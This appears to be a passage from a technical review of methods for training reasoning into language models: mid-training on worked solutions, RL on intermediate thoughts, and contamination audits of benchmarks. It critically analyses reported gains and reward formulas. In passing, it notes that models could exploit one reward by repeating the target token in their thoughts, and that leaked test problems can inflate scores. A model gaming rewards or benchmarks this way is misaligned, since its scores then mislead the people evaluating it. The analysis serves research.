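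They suggest that Nemotron-H's score fell because the habit of long reasoning conflicted with the direct solutions it already used. This doesn't explain why the model gained 27 points under the main protocol. If we take its better result at each stage, the gain is 10 points, from 66.6 to 76.6. That comparison mixes protocols, but it roughly indicates how much of the 27-point gain might disappear if the base model had a suitable prompt.

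### Reinforcement learning with and without mid-training

RL can help show whether a model lacks the ability to find an answer or only the right form for giving it, because a model that lacks only the form should learn it quickly when RL rewards it. Runwal and colleagues therefore also applied RL directly to four base models, without mid-training. AIME scores stayed near zero for Granite-3.3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, though Nemotron-H made moderate progress. With RL alone, Granite-3.3 finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 lower in code and 5 lower in science than it did with both mid-training and RL.

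With both stages, the average over mathematics, code and science rose from 7.5 to 29.7 for Llama-3.1, from 9.2 to 35.1 for Mistral-7B and from 11.2 to 41.8 for Granite-3.3. These are gains of 22 to 31 points over the base models. IBM Research describes the result as "29 to 42 points higher" than RL alone, but 29 to 42 is the range of the final scores.

The failure on AIME is evidence that mid-training taught more than an answer format, but the comparison favoured the mid-trained models. RL here used an algorithm called GRPO, in which a model writes 16 answers to a problem, and each answer i with reward r_i receives the weight

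$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong and equally well formatted, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Runwal and colleagues chose the mathematics problems by testing the mid-trained Granite-3.3 and keeping those that it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would rarely solve such problems, so it would rarely get a useful signal. Easier problems might have given it a start. The base models also had less training in total, a difference that compute-matched experiments on smaller models remove.

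RL on mathematics and code alone unexpectedly raised science scores too. After mid-training on all three subjects, Granite-3.3 went from 29.1 to 52.9 on GPQA-Diamond through this RL. The RL probably didn't teach the model much science. It more likely helped the model use knowledge it already had, or simply finish its answers.

The choice of mid-training data still mattered. When neither stage included science, the same model reached only 35.5. The science solutions made a difference of 10 points before RL and 17 points after it. They may have taught the model facts or methods, or given it practice in answering science questions, but the scores don't show which of these explains the gain.

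Runwal and colleagues also report that RL enabled Granite-3.3 to solve programming problems that had been "unsolvable" after mid-training, meaning that it had failed all 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row on nearly one problem in five, so Granite-3.3 could probably have solved some of these problems before RL if given more attempts.

### What the models lost

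After mid-training, Granite-3.3's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of everyday situations, fell from 83.5 to 78.1. Its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Winogrande, which tests whether models can tell what pronouns refer to, also fell by more than 5 points each. These results don't support the lay summary of *PRISM*, which describes mid-training as "preserving everything they already knew".

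The average score on the older leaderboard tests hardly changed, going from 66.2 to 66.5. An 18-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, offset an average drop of about 3 points on the other five tests.

The largest loss was in finding information in long texts. On RULER, which tests this ability, Granite-3.3's score with inputs of 128,000 tokens dropped from 59.1 to 6.5 after mid-training on mathematics and code. The mid-training had used only passages of up to 8,192 tokens. The researchers then averaged the model's weights from before and after mid-training, with the earlier weights contributing 15%, and trained the result for 1,000 steps on long texts. This raised the RULER score to 42.2 and the average code score from 10.7 to 25.5, but the GPQA-Diamond score fell to 15.8.

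### Longer answers and changed weights

Mid-training made answers much longer. In the second MATH500 protocol, the median answer grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens for Granite-3.3, from 158 to 1,052 for Llama-3.1, and from 452 to 1,928 for Nemotron-H. Runwal and colleagues interpret this as the models learning to break problems into steps. But a model trained on long solutions would probably write long answers whether or not the steps were useful. Nemotron-H's accuracy fell even though its answers became about four times as long.

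The researchers also measured how far the weights moved. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed the weights overall by 17.5% of their original size, and RL changed them by 0.03%. The researchers describe mid-training as a dense restructuring of the model and RL as a sparse refinement. The training settings could explain much of this contrast, because mid-training used a learning rate 100 times higher and 25 times as many steps.

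The size of the weight change also doesn't indicate what a model learned. Mid-training with and without science data moved the weights of Granite-3.3 almost equally far, but the two versions later differed by 17 points on GPQA-Diamond. The weights had moved in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 between the changes, where 1 would mean the same direction. This shows that the data influenced where the weights ended up, but it doesn't show whether they came to encode a method, a set of facts or a style.

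Another measurement compared the models' internal activity. For a set of texts, let each row of X be one model's average activity on one text, and let Y be the same for another model, with the mean of each column subtracted. Their similarity is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern relative to one another. At the final layer of Granite-3.3, the similarity between the base and mid-trained models was about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia text. Mid-training had therefore changed how the model represents mathematics more than how it represents general text.

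The similarity between each mid-trained model and its version after RL was above 0.998 at every layer, yet during RL Llama-3.1's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 43.1% to 64.6%. The similarity measure can therefore miss changes that matter for reasoning. It also averages over a whole text that the model reads, so it doesn't track the individual steps as the model writes a solution.

### Llama and Qwen under the same reinforcement learning

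OctoThinker, by Wang and colleagues, began with the observation that two base models of the same size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, responded differently to the same RL. Qwen improved substantially on easy and hard problems, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama kept repeating itself, improved only slightly, and got worse on GSM8K. The researchers suspected a difference in pre-training, but the companies had not published the details. Leaked test problems may also account for some of Qwen's results.

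They then tried different mid-training data on Llama before RL. After mid-training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text from either MegaMath-Web-Pro or FineMath-4plus, the models had fairly similar scores. After RL, the MegaMath-Web-Pro model was much better, while the FineMath-4plus model had gained little and its output had become repetitive. Testing the models only before RL would have missed most of this difference in data quality.

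Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions made no difference after RL. Long traces, in which the writer may reconsider and backtrack, helped considerably but made RL unstable, with sudden falls in accuracy and very long answers. RL became stable only after the researchers changed the prompt and raised the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. When they added just 1% instruction and chat data, the short solutions began to help after about 200 steps of RL. So little chat data is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so this result also suggests that an important part of the benefit comes from how a model responds to a question.

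Finally, they trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion tokens with short solutions, long traces or a mixture of the two. At 3 billion parameters, the short-solution version scored 31.4 on MATH500 before RL, and the long-trace version scored 25.8. After RL, the long-trace version did best and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the others were slightly behind, especially on hard problems. At 1 billion parameters, the long-trace version was slightly worse than the others, so the benefit may depend on model size.

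Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit of extending mid-training from 70 billion to 100 billion tokens appeared only after RL. In PRISM, by contrast, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model got 86% of its mathematics gain with a third of the largest token budget, and Runwal and colleagues conclude that the benefits largely level off. But they compared these budgets without RL, so they may have missed a difference like the one Wang and colleagues found.

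### Reasoning data from the start of pre-training

If worked solutions help in the middle of training, they might help more at the beginning. In the NVIDIA study *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline received no reasoning data. Each of the other three drew 20% of its tokens from a large and varied collection of reasoning data, a small collection of long reasoning traces from strong models, or both.

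Before any fine-tuning, mid-training on the varied collection raised the MATH500 score from 34.6 to 68.4 and the GSM8K score from 59.7 to 82.7. The prompts included four worked examples for MATH500 and eight for GSM8K. The baseline could copy the answer format from these examples, so format explains less of this gain than it does in PRISM. However, more than half of the collection was mathematics in question-and-answer form, so mid-training had included problems similar to those in the tests.

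The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the long traces. The average score over mathematics, science, code and instruction-following was 29.9 for the baseline, 37.3 for the model that had already seen the long traces, 46.7 for the one that had seen the varied collection, and 51.0 for the one that had seen both. The last two models had been level before fine-tuning, so the benefit of adding the long traces to pre-training appeared only afterwards. OctoThinker's result was similar, but it used RL instead of fine-tuning.

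Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. It reached 34.0, still below every model with reasoning data in pre-training. They conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak foundation, but the comparison was unequal. The other models had received 200 billion reasoning tokens before fine-tuning started. The original fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens if each was as long as the average long trace (about 10,000 tokens). Even doubled, that would be less than half of what the other models saw across pre-training and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used a much lower learning rate than pre-training. The result shows that doubling the fine-tuning data wasn't enough, but a larger increase might have been.

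The kind of fine-tuning data made a larger difference than the doubling. The three models with reasoning data in pre-training averaged 31.5 after fine-tuning on the varied collection and 45.0 after fine-tuning on the long traces.

After RL, the model with both collections averaged 56.7 and the baseline averaged 37.9. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2 and 12.3. Part of the gap in the averages comes from the baseline getting worse at MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It scored 61.7 after pre-training, with examples in the prompt, then 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after RL. If it had kept its original score, the gap in the averages would have been about 2.6 points smaller. After fine-tuning, the baseline scored 15.9 on GPQA-Diamond and the model with only the long traces scored 8.5, both well below chance.

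### Mid-training or fine-tuning

None of these experiments trains two copies of a model on the same worked solutions, one through mid-training and the other through ordinary fine-tuning. PRISM compares a mid-trained model with one that never saw the solutions. Wang and colleagues compare different mid-training mixtures. Akter and colleagues come closest, but they compare pre-training with fine-tuning and use unequal amounts of data. Liu and colleagues, who trained small models from scratch, instead examine what mid-training adds before fine-tuning.

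Comparing mid-training with fine-tuning matters because the two stages can use nearly the same text. PRISM's mathematics data came largely from the Nemotron Post-Training collection, and its chat data included examples compiled for supervised fine-tuning. The mid-training of *EngGPT2* used only post-training and reasoning data, without general web text. Such a stage may differ from fine-tuning in little more than its size, learning rate and place in the schedule.

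A fair experiment would start with two copies of one base model, give both the same solutions the same number of times, but only one during mid-training, and then train both with the same RL. If the mid-trained copy did better, the benefit would come from the timing or from mixing the solutions with general text. If the copies did equally well, the gains in these studies would come from the worked solutions rather than from anything special about mid-training.

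### Imitation of stronger models

Stronger models wrote many of the solutions. The reasoning data in PRISM and OctoThinker includes traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model that had learned to reason through RL. Akter and colleagues say that strong teacher models wrote their long traces. The mid-trained Granite-3.3 begins its solution to the car problem with "Okay, let's see", and later stops to say "Wait" and check its result, as R1 often does. These phrases show that it had picked up the teacher's style, but not whether it had also learned the teacher's methods, although style alone would hardly be enough to solve a third of the problems on AIME.

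This complicates the comparison between RL with and without mid-training. A base model that goes straight to RL has to develop useful ways of reasoning on its own, while a mid-trained model has already trained on many thousands of examples from a teacher model that used them. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the teacher's own RL. These experiments don't show that worked solutions could raise the abilities of a model that has no stronger model to learn from.

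OctoThinker provides some evidence that the gains don't depend entirely on such traces. Good mathematical web text alone made RL on Llama much more effective, although a model had rewritten the web pages to make them clearer. None of these studies compares a stronger model's solutions with an equal number written by people or by the student model itself. Wang and colleagues list mid-training without distillation from such models as future work, along with separating question-and-answer format from content.

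## Benchmark scores after mid-training that rewards intermediate thoughts

When a model trains on worked solutions, it imitates reasoning that a person or a stronger model wrote. A smaller group of methods has the model write its own thoughts and rewards those that help it predict ordinary text. In principle these methods need neither a teacher nor problems with known answers, because the text shows which prediction was right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early example, Quiet-STaR (2024), in which the model writes a hidden thought at every token. The reward is the log-probability of the next token minus a baseline, such as its log-probability without the thought.

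### A reward for the right next token

According to Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), models could exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in the thought. Their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), uses a simpler reward. The model reads the start of a text, writes a thought and then predicts what comes next. It earns 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the thought says.

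The training text was 4,428 competition problems with solutions. A small model first picked out the hard positions, where it spread its probability over many possible tokens. The model being trained, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show whether RPT could teach a base model to reason.

On the easiest of three test sets, this model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without a thought and only 3.3% with one. After RPT, it predicted 45.1% correctly with a thought, 3.5 points above its original score without one. Most of the improvement therefore came from reversing the drop in accuracy that thinking had caused at first.

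On 200 mathematics problems, RPT raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3%, a difference of about ten problems. After further RL, accuracy was 58.3% with RPT and 52.7% without it. Ordinary next-token training on the same text cut accuracy to 10.7%, but this is a weak baseline, because a 40-point drop suggests that the short, polished solutions had made the model stop producing long traces. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, RPT raised the average from 68.9 to 71.1, with mathematics up 5.5 points and economics down 3.

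The published thoughts are mostly about wording. In one, the text is a lesson on vectors that breaks off after "go over some", and the model considers which words usually follow that phrase in teaching materials. This is a sensible way to guess the next word, but it involves no work with vectors. Dong and colleagues also counted words that suggest particular kinds of reasoning. They treated "probably" and "something like" as signs of "hypothesis", and found 162% more of them than when the starting model solved problems. A model would naturally use these words when guessing a word.

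### A reward for raising the probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give partial credit. Their reward for a thought c before token x_t is

$$r(c) = \ln\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{\bar p_\phi(x_t)}$$

Here p_θ is the current model's probability for the token after it has written the thought. The baseline p̄_φ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that writes no thought. Much as in GRPO, the algorithm samples G thoughts for the same token and gives each the weight

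$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(r(c_i) - \bar r\right)$$

where r̄ is their average reward.

Suppose a text reads "On Tuesday evening the shop has", and the next token is "34". The copy gives "34" a probability of 0.2. One thought raises the probability to 0.6 and another lowers it to 0.1. Their rewards are ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10 and ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69, and their weights are +1.79 and −1.79.

The baseline is the same for every thought about a given token, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average reward. The published update therefore compares thoughts only with one another, not with predicting the token without a thought. If the copy had given "34" a probability of 0.9, both thoughts would have made the prediction worse, with rewards of −0.41 and −2.20, but their weights would still be +1.79 and −1.79. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the update can reinforce the least harmful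 of several harmful thoughts, and they show that this still raises the expected reward. But they also credit the baseline with preventing inflated rewards, which it can't do if it cancels.

### Helpful thoughts and valid thoughts

These methods reward thoughts that make the actual continuation more likely, whether or not the thoughts are valid. The solution to the lamp problem with two wrong signs ends in 34, so it would help a model predict "34" as much as a correct solution would. Correct reasoning can lower the reward, for example if the text misprints the answer as 43. RPT would also give no reward for "34" if the text said "thirty-four".

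The RLP paper argues that useful thoughts must carry real information, because the reward depends on the token in the text. A thought that makes the model more confident in a wrong token loses reward. The paper proves that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss. It adds that the gains appear on tests with checkable answers and persist after later RL, which would not be expected if the model had only become more confident.

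This is a good argument against one form of cheating, but it doesn't show that the thoughts are valid. The model generates its thought before it receives the next token, so the thought is statistically independent of that token given the earlier text. The paper's proof relies on this independence. Strictly speaking, the thought therefore can't add information about the token and can only help the model use what is already in the text or in its parameters. Working out 30 + 10 − 6 is one way to do that, and recalling how similar texts usually continue is another.

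In their published example, which is of the second kind, a news story about a school ornament competition stops at "The four winning classes will", and the thought predicts a detail such as what the classes receive. The researchers read 50 thoughts and judged them grammatical and relevant, but they don't report checking any inferences.

Rewards for final answers have a similar weakness, because a model gets the same reward whether it derived the answer or found it by searching. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages models to guess and verify. Checking each step would address this, but it is easiest on synthetic problems where a program can supply the correct intermediate results.

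### What RLP gained

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one billion tokens of general text, mathematics textbooks and academic papers, using either RLP or ordinary next-token training. RLP trained on only one random token per document. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and three science and general-knowledge tests. The mathematics averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper divides the sum of five scores by six.

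| Training | Mathematics | Science | Mathematics after post-training | Science after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Next-token | 36.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| RLP | 38.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, RLP scored only about one point higher than ordinary training in mathematics. Most of its advantage came from the other tests, where ordinary training lowered the average score. After identical post-training, RLP led by 1.7 points in mathematics and 3 points in science.

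RLP uses much more computation per token of text than ordinary training because it samples 16 thoughts for each prediction. To compensate, the researchers ran another experiment in which ordinary training used 35 times as much text. The average score was 34.2 for the base model, 38.0 after ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, and 43.4 after RLP on 170 million. The comparison favored ordinary training because it treated generating a token as taking as much computation as training on one, when generating takes about a third of the operations. Extra computation alone is therefore unlikely to explain RLP's gain.

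RLP improved mathematics scores by similar amounts regardless of the subject of the training text. The base model averaged 36.0 on four mathematics tests. RLP raised this to 46.5 with competition mathematics, 47.7 with academic papers and 48.9 with web pages. The researchers conclude that RLP can learn transferable reasoning from ordinary text. Another possible explanation is that RLP mainly taught the model to think at length before answering, a habit that doesn't depend on subject.

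Their experiments on thought length show how much this habit could matter. When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the MATH500 score after RLP was 1.0, compared with 48.5 for the base model. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the score after RLP was 62.3. A short training run is very unlikely to have erased the model's mathematical ability, so the model had probably learned to write too little, or had too little room to work out its answers if the limit also applied during the test.

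The matched-compute baseline wasn't trained to write thoughts, so it can't separate the effect of practice at writing thoughts from the effect of choosing good ones. The paper doesn't report a control that trains on the model's own thoughts with random rewards, which would separate these effects. It also doesn't report a test that replaces the thoughts with irrelevant text, which would show whether their content mattered. Other experiments have found that meaningless traces can help models, so the content may not have mattered.

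RLP also raised the average score of a partly trained version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano from 42.8 to 61.3. However, its MATH500 score fell slightly, from 80.0 to 78.7, and its score on AMC23, a school mathematics competition, fell from 70.6 to 57.2. Its MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 78.8, but much of that rise probably came from answering in a better form, since the base model reached 73.6 after ordinary post-training. After post-training, the RLP model outscored the base model in mathematics, 74.9 to 70.2. In science, it led 64.5 to 58.9 when the models always chose the most probable token, but trailed 64.8 to 66.9 when they sampled their answers.

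The researchers also compared RLP with RPT on the same small base model, with rewards on a similar number of tokens. RLP scored 46.0 in mathematics and 38.8 in science, while RPT scored 36.7 and 34.4. One likely reason is that RPT gives no signal when every prediction is wrong, which happens often with a weak model. RLP can still rank the thoughts in that case.

### Thoughts inserted by a teacher

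*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's thinking mid-training, which starts with imitation. A teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts at suitable points in web pages and mathematical text, and the student learns to predict both the text and the thoughts with the ordinary loss. The student then reads the start of a passage, writes its own thought and continues the passage. It earns a reward of 1 if the teacher judges that the continuation matches the original well enough, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a related method that uses the next sentence as its target.

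The main experiment used Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, before and after identical RL on mathematics problems.

| Mid-training | Before RL post-training | After RL post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Original text | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Teacher's thoughts, then RL on the student's thoughts | 33.9 | 38.4 |

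Meta's summary, *Thinking Mid-training*, reports a 3.2-fold improvement in the score after post-training, from 12.0 without any mid-training to 38.4 with it. Rewarding the student's own thoughts added only 3.6 points over imitating the teacher's thoughts alone, so most of the improvement came from the teacher. The summary also reports a ninefold gain before post-training, but the scores in the full paper show a gain of about sevenfold.

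The multiples are large partly because the starting scores are so low. The base model scored 1.1% on MATH500, and only 10.4% after RL post-training. Llama-3.1-8B scored twice that in Wang and colleagues' test with worked examples in the prompt. The comparison is approximate because Tan and colleagues use both model names for their base model, but it suggests that the base model could do more than its score showed. Still, the full method reached 46.1%, far more than Llama-3.1-8B scored with worked examples.

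RL on thoughts also seems to produce some of the gains that would otherwise come from post-training. RL post-training raised the average by 12.6 points without RL on thoughts, but by only 4.5 points after it.

The method helped Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, much less. Its average score was 59.0 before mid-training and 59.5 after the full method, calculated from the individual scores because the printed averages don't match them. Imitating the teacher's thoughts first lowered the average to 42.9, and RL then brought it back up. This fits the idea that the method mainly gives a model abilities or habits that Qwen already had, though it doesn't show which of the two it gives.

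In the paper's reward formula, the judge receives only the student's continuation and the original one, so a thought can get the full reward even if it contains a false step or is unrelated to the continuation.

### A budget for thinking

Reinforcement Mid-Training, by Tian and colleagues, keeps RPT's reward for the exact next token but adds a reward for length. The target length at step t of T is

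$$B_t = \max\left(B_{\min}, \left\lfloor B_0\,\gamma^{t/T}\right\rfloor\right)$$

With the paper's settings of B₀ = 800 and γ = 0.2, the target length falls from 800 tokens to 160. The length reward is greatest when a thought is exactly the target length and declines steadily on either side. Training begins with tokens that are easier to predict and gradually moves to harder ones. The model also trains on all the tokens that RL doesn't use, through ordinary next-token prediction with a loss weight of 0.1.

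The headline gain of 64.91% is the relative increase in next-token accuracy from 35.9% for RPT to 59.1% for a model built on Qwen3-14B. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model Dong and colleagues had used for RPT, accuracy was 46.9%, a relative gain of about 31%. Removing ordinary next-token prediction lowered this to 33.8%, below RPT. Much of the improvement therefore depends on next-token prediction rather than on rewarded thoughts.

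The researchers tested the models on 600 mathematics problems after RL post-training. Their method raised the R1-Distill model's score from 51.0% without mid-training to 54.7%, while RPT lowered it to 48.5%. For Qwen3-14B, their method raised the score from 54.2% to 64.3%.

These gains may partly reflect shorter answers. The post-training limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Before that training, R1-Distill scored only 23.0%, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 51.2% on other problems from the same collection with a limit of 32,000 tokens. If the test also used the 4,096-token limit, a model that had learned to be brief would have an advantage even if it reasoned no better.

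Here too, the reward does not depend on the thought's content. A thought of the right length earns partial credit even when the prediction is wrong. In the researchers' example, the text answers a question about six students leaving a row. It introduces p, the probability that nobody has to get past anyone else, and breaks off after "is the". After a thought about grammar and context, their model correctly predicts "probability", which requires no progress on the problem.

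### Comments as plans for code

RA3, an Apple method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, applies the idea to Python programs. Before each line, the model can either continue directly or write a short comment, such as one announcing a dummy node at the head of a list. The reward for a line is

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) - c\,\mathbf{1}[z_t \text{ is a comment}]$$

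Here a_t is the line in the original program, s_t is the code before it, z_t is the model's choice to comment or continue, and c is a penalty for commenting. A comment also receives credit for the next few lines, because it may describe a plan for several of them. After a short period of RL, the model adds comments to the training programs and trains on the commented programs by ordinary next-token prediction.

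The theory behind RA3 treats such a plan as one long action, which leaves RL with fewer decisions to learn. In an idealised setting, the bound on the number of training rounds includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to rewards one step later. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100. If every action lasts five steps, γ becomes 0.99⁵ and the factor falls to about 20. The theorem doesn't establish whether the comments describe the code correctly.

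On four sets of programming problems, RA3 raised average pass@1 above that of ordinary training on the same programs, from 25.3 to 29.8 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 41.7 to 46.6 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was only 1.2 points, from 47.7 to 48.9. Pass@5 also rose, by 1.5 to 3.5 points, so RA3 helped the models solve some problems that they would otherwise have failed in five attempts. The RA3 models also learned faster and scored higher in later RL.

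These tests run the finished programs, so they check the code but not the comments. A comment that misdescribes an algorithm but mentions the right variable can still make the next line more likely.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the penalty for commenting, which gives the most direct evidence on whether comments that help prediction also make the model better at programming. With the usual penalty of 0.05, a comment earned reward only if it made the original code at least about 5% more likely, and the model commented before fewer than 40% of lines. With a penalty of 0.2, it stopped commenting. With a very small penalty, it commented before almost every line, because some comment nearly always made the next line easier to predict. Those extra comments earned reward, but the model was no better at programming than one trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

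## Tests with leaked, altered and new problems

A benchmark score can also rise because the training data included the test problems. If a model was trained on a web page with the lamp problem and its worked solution, it can reproduce the steps and the answer even if it couldn't solve the problem for a delivery of 15 lamps. Checking the steps wouldn't expose this, because every step is correct.

The risk of contamination is probably greater in mid-training than in pre-training, because mid-training data contain a much larger share of exam and competition problems. Models also seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training, according to research cited in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it for test problems and have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

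### Completing a question from its opening words

One test for leaked problems is to give the model only part of a question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut problems off after 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and had models continue them. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in the benchmark, then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

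Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on older and newer tests, in percent.

| Test | Exact completion from 60% | Right answer, full problem | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from 40% |
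|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

On AIME 2024, the model got four of the 30 problems right whether it had the full text of each problem or less than half of it. On AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5, it got five right with the full text and none with 60% of it. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data.

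The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B is less informative for answers than for completions, because that model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly and could hardly have done well on incomplete ones. The instruction-tuned version of Llama is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the problems correctly when given the full text and 15.0% when given 60% of it, so it kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. Llama's 15.0% is also evidence that some problems can be answered without their endings, although a few of them may have been in its training data too.

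A model can also guess the ending of a problem it has never seen. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama-3.1-8B exactly completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which were written after Meta trained it. Given the first 60%, it completed none, so the 60% condition is the better test for leaked problems.

Qwen's ability to reproduce the question about 2²⁴ doesn't show that it had memorised the answer, because it could have worked out the answer by listing the divisors of 24. Wu and colleagues also found that the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, but this would be expected whether it had memorised them or could do the arithmetic.

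The audit does not show which training stage leaked the problems, because it tested finished models whose training data are private. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the general Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems, while the mathematical version completed 54.6%. The extra training in mathematics may have contained more copies of the problems, or it may have made the model better at recalling copies it had already seen.

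The newer Qwen3 models gave similar results. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. Post-training probably did not erase most of what the model had memorized, since Qwen3-8B still answered 21.4% of the cut-off problems correctly. It more likely taught the model to respond to a text instead of continuing it. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a post-trained model is free of contamination.

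### Random rewards

Leaked problems can distort a before-and-after comparison even if the model had seen them before both tests, because training can make it recall them more often. This may explain a strange result in RL. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

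Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. One proposed mechanism depends on clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let ε be the limit, for example 0.2. When rewards are random, the average update pushes ρ with a strength of

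$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where μ is positive. Between the limits, upward and downward pushes cancel. Beyond them, clipping removes the push that would carry ρ further away and leaves the one that brings it back. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can drift either way and return. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, and a token that was already likely becomes more likely still.

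Researchers disagree about what this strengthens. Wu and colleagues think it strengthens memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues think it strengthens a useful strategy Qwen had already learned, reasoning in the style of computer code.

Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent improvement, even with correct rewards, came from the model getting used to the chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the bare problem, but 50.6% when the problem came in the official chat format. This 21.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards.

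To separate memory from ability, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with up to 20 operations. They then applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 700 problems of five steps or 700 problems of ten steps, and kept 300 of each for testing. Because the answers were long decimals, which the model would rarely match exactly, they gave partial credit. An answer a to a problem with the correct answer b earned

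$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\,1\right)$$

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. When the experimenters inverted the rewards, so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

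Wu and colleagues take this as ruling out the idea that random rewards work because Qwen is good at mathematics. But besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from those in MATH-500 in that they require exact calculation with awkward numbers and no choice of method. A code-like way of setting up a problem could help with competition questions but be of little use here. A better test would apply random rewards to new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 is closer to such a test, and most of the gains disappear there, which favours contamination as the explanation, but AIME problems are also harder.

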